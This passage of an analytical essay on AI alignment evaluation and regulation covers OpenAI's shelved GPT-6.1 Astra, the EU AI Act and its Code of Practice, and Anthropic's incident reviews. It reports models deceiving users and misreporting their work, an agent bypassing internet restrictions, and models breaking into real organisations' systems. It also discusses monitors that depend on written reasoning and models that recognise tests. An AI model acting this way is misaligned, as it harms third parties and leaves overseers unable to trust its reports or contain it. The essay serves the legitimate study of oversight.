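Readers also need to check what an outside evaluator examined. Anthropic's announcement mentions METR's testing just before its claim about the alignment audit. But METR (2026) tested how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, and states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text.

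Outsiders would struggle to repeat most of this work. OpenAI ran its tests of restrictions, and Anthropic its tests of agents, without the safeguards in the finished products. Customers normally can't switch these safeguards off, so they test the model and safeguards together. The tests also change. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added results from updated versions of some alignment tests, so anyone trying to confirm a figure has to know which version of the test produced it.

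### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it described its work to users.

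These are OpenAI's own statements. The details of the tests come from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets repeat. The model reportedly behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to the New York Times. The accounts by Rai, Mint and NDTV Profit give no failure rates, so readers can't compare the model with Sol, which OpenAI released and which did badly on several of the tests above.

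The reports also differ on how final the decision is. Rai writes that OpenAI "shelved" the release, NDTV Profit writes that OpenAI "scrapped" it, and Mint calls it a pause in its headline. Mint also reports that a different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI assessed alignment separately from capability. Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, but this did not make up for its failures on scope and honesty. An average score would have let the improvement offset those failures. Suppose a company requires at least 80 points each for persistence and staying within scope. A model whose scores go from 82 and 85 to 95 and 75 has a higher average, 85 instead of 83.5, but it now fails the scope requirement.

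The two properties can still be related in practice. Jain described a trade-off between them, and training could produce one. If the benefits assistant can't open a claimant's tax record, a persistent assistant might look for a colleague's password where a lazy one would give up. Training that rewards finishing the job can encourage both useful persistence and persistence that ignores limits. OpenAI could refuse to trade one score against the other when deciding on the release, but its engineers still have to deal with the way the same training can affect both.

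### What the EU's AI Act requires

Unlike a release standard that a company sets and can change itself, a law binds every supplier. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so it would cover the benefits assistant. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

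Article 13, on transparency, requires that the office be able to interpret the assistant's output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that state the assistant's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could affect them. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The officials in charge must be able to understand the assistant's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The article covers accidental errors and faults as well as attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

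The EU AI Act covers explainability and reproducibility only in part. Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. A refused claimant needs this kind of explanation. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs automatically, which would help an official reconstruct a refusal six months later. Neither article requires the supplier to be able to train the same model again.

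None of these articles is about alignment. An inspector who checked only Articles 13 to 15 might find nothing wrong with the assistant that applies the income limit only in files that officials are likely to read. The accuracy figure in the instructions will be high if the supplier measures it on reviewed files. The assistant may also handle typing errors and forged documents well, and officials can override every decision they look at. The Act also requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and keep collecting data on how the system performs in use, and it requires a public office to assess the effect on people's rights before it first uses the system. These duties could expose the problem, but only if somebody thought of unreviewed files as a risk.

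The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards. It doesn't specify, for instance, what error rate is "appropriate" for benefit claims. A supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, which included risk management, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not alignment. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and didn't release their first draft for the Act, on quality management, for public comment until that October. The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the later dates.

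### Misalignment in the Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models such as Astra and Opus have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, those that could pose large-scale ("systemic") risks to the public or society.

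The Code lists a model's tendencies separately from its capabilities. The tendencies to consider include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Alignment is therefore listed separately from unreliable performance, which is close to a lack of robustness. Developers must also assess the risk of people losing control of a model, which the Code links to misalignment, deception and evasion of oversight.

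Under two further commitments in the Code, developers must describe how they intend the model to behave and make their evaluations scientifically valid and reproducible. The description must include the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions, which gives evaluators a standard set in advance. The second commitment treats reproducibility as a condition for good evidence about the other properties, much as Wing does.

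The Code doesn't set the target, though, and it covers misalignment only when it poses large-scale risks. It wouldn't cover a polite letter that wrongly refuses a cleaner's claim, unless the same fault affected a great many people.

### Why robustness is easier to require

An inspector can test robustness without deciding what the law on housing benefit should be. She could add spelling mistakes to 1,000 claims, submit both the original and altered versions, and count the decisions that change. Documentation is even easier to check, because she only has to see whether the supplier has described the training data, the tests and the known limits. Both duties also resemble long-standing legal requirements for machines and medical equipment.

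A duty of alignment would have to specify what the system should be aligned with, and the treasurer, caseworker and claimant disagree about that. If lawmakers chose one detailed set of values for every AI system, many people would object even if they liked the choice. The inspector would also need to know what the system tends to do when nobody checks, and a limited set of tests can't establish that. If nobody can verify compliance, the duty may go unenforced, or officials may have too much freedom to punish whatever they dislike.

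One can object that European law already imposes values. The AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to manage risks to fundamental rights. Equality, privacy and human dignity are moral as well as legal commitments. Even accuracy depends on someone setting a standard for which benefit decisions are correct.

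This objection is largely right, and it shows that lawmakers don't have to stay neutral about values. But these duties fall on companies and public bodies, and they mostly concern what happens to people, not what a model pursues. If the assistant treats a claimant worse because of her origin, she can challenge the decision without proving anything about the network's aims. But a bad aim may go unnoticed until it causes harm. The cost-cutting assistant violates nobody's rights while the supplier is still testing it, which is the best time to find the fault. Rights-based duties therefore need to be supported by alignment tests, and the duty to manage foreseeable risks gives inspectors some basis for asking to see the results.

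### One failure under several headings

Serious failures don't always fit under one heading. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Such a case could be classed under capability, because the model had the skill to get in. It also raises a question of alignment, because the model acted against an organisation that had nothing to do with the test. The cases were failures of containment too, and they raise questions about monitoring because Anthropic found them in a retrospective review.

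Anthropic used the incidents to revise its view of alignment. If each team had recorded only its own part, the cyber team might have reported a strong result. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5, even though that model did best on the alignment audit. This seems sensible, because a better score on simulated scenarios doesn't cancel the evidence from real incidents.

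Protecting against a failure may not require knowing which property failed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, automatic filters and later detection of abuse as layers of defence. OpenAI intends its stronger cyber protections to stop harmful actions whether a user or the model itself causes them. Developers still need to know the cause to fix the problem, since banning a malicious user won't help if the model attacked something on its own initiative.

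The evidence under one heading can also depend on another. In the replay of 54,218 employees' tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The monitor judged the models largely by their written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The improvement would disappear if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's. A gap that large seems unlikely, and tests that look at the models' actions also favour Astra. But OpenAI's stated reason for releasing Astra despite the decline in monitorability is its better alignment results, and part of the evidence for those results depends on monitorability.

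A written argument that connects the headings is a better safeguard than a longer list of scores. Anthropic's Risk Report makes such an argument from four claims: that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that other measures would probably limit the damage. An outsider can challenge any of these claims and see what depends on it.

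The claims support each other less if they share a weakness. The Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect several claims. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic document, also points out that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour for unrelated reasons, about 1% gets past both, but as much as 10% can if both rely on the same mistaken assumption, even though they appear to confirm each other independently.
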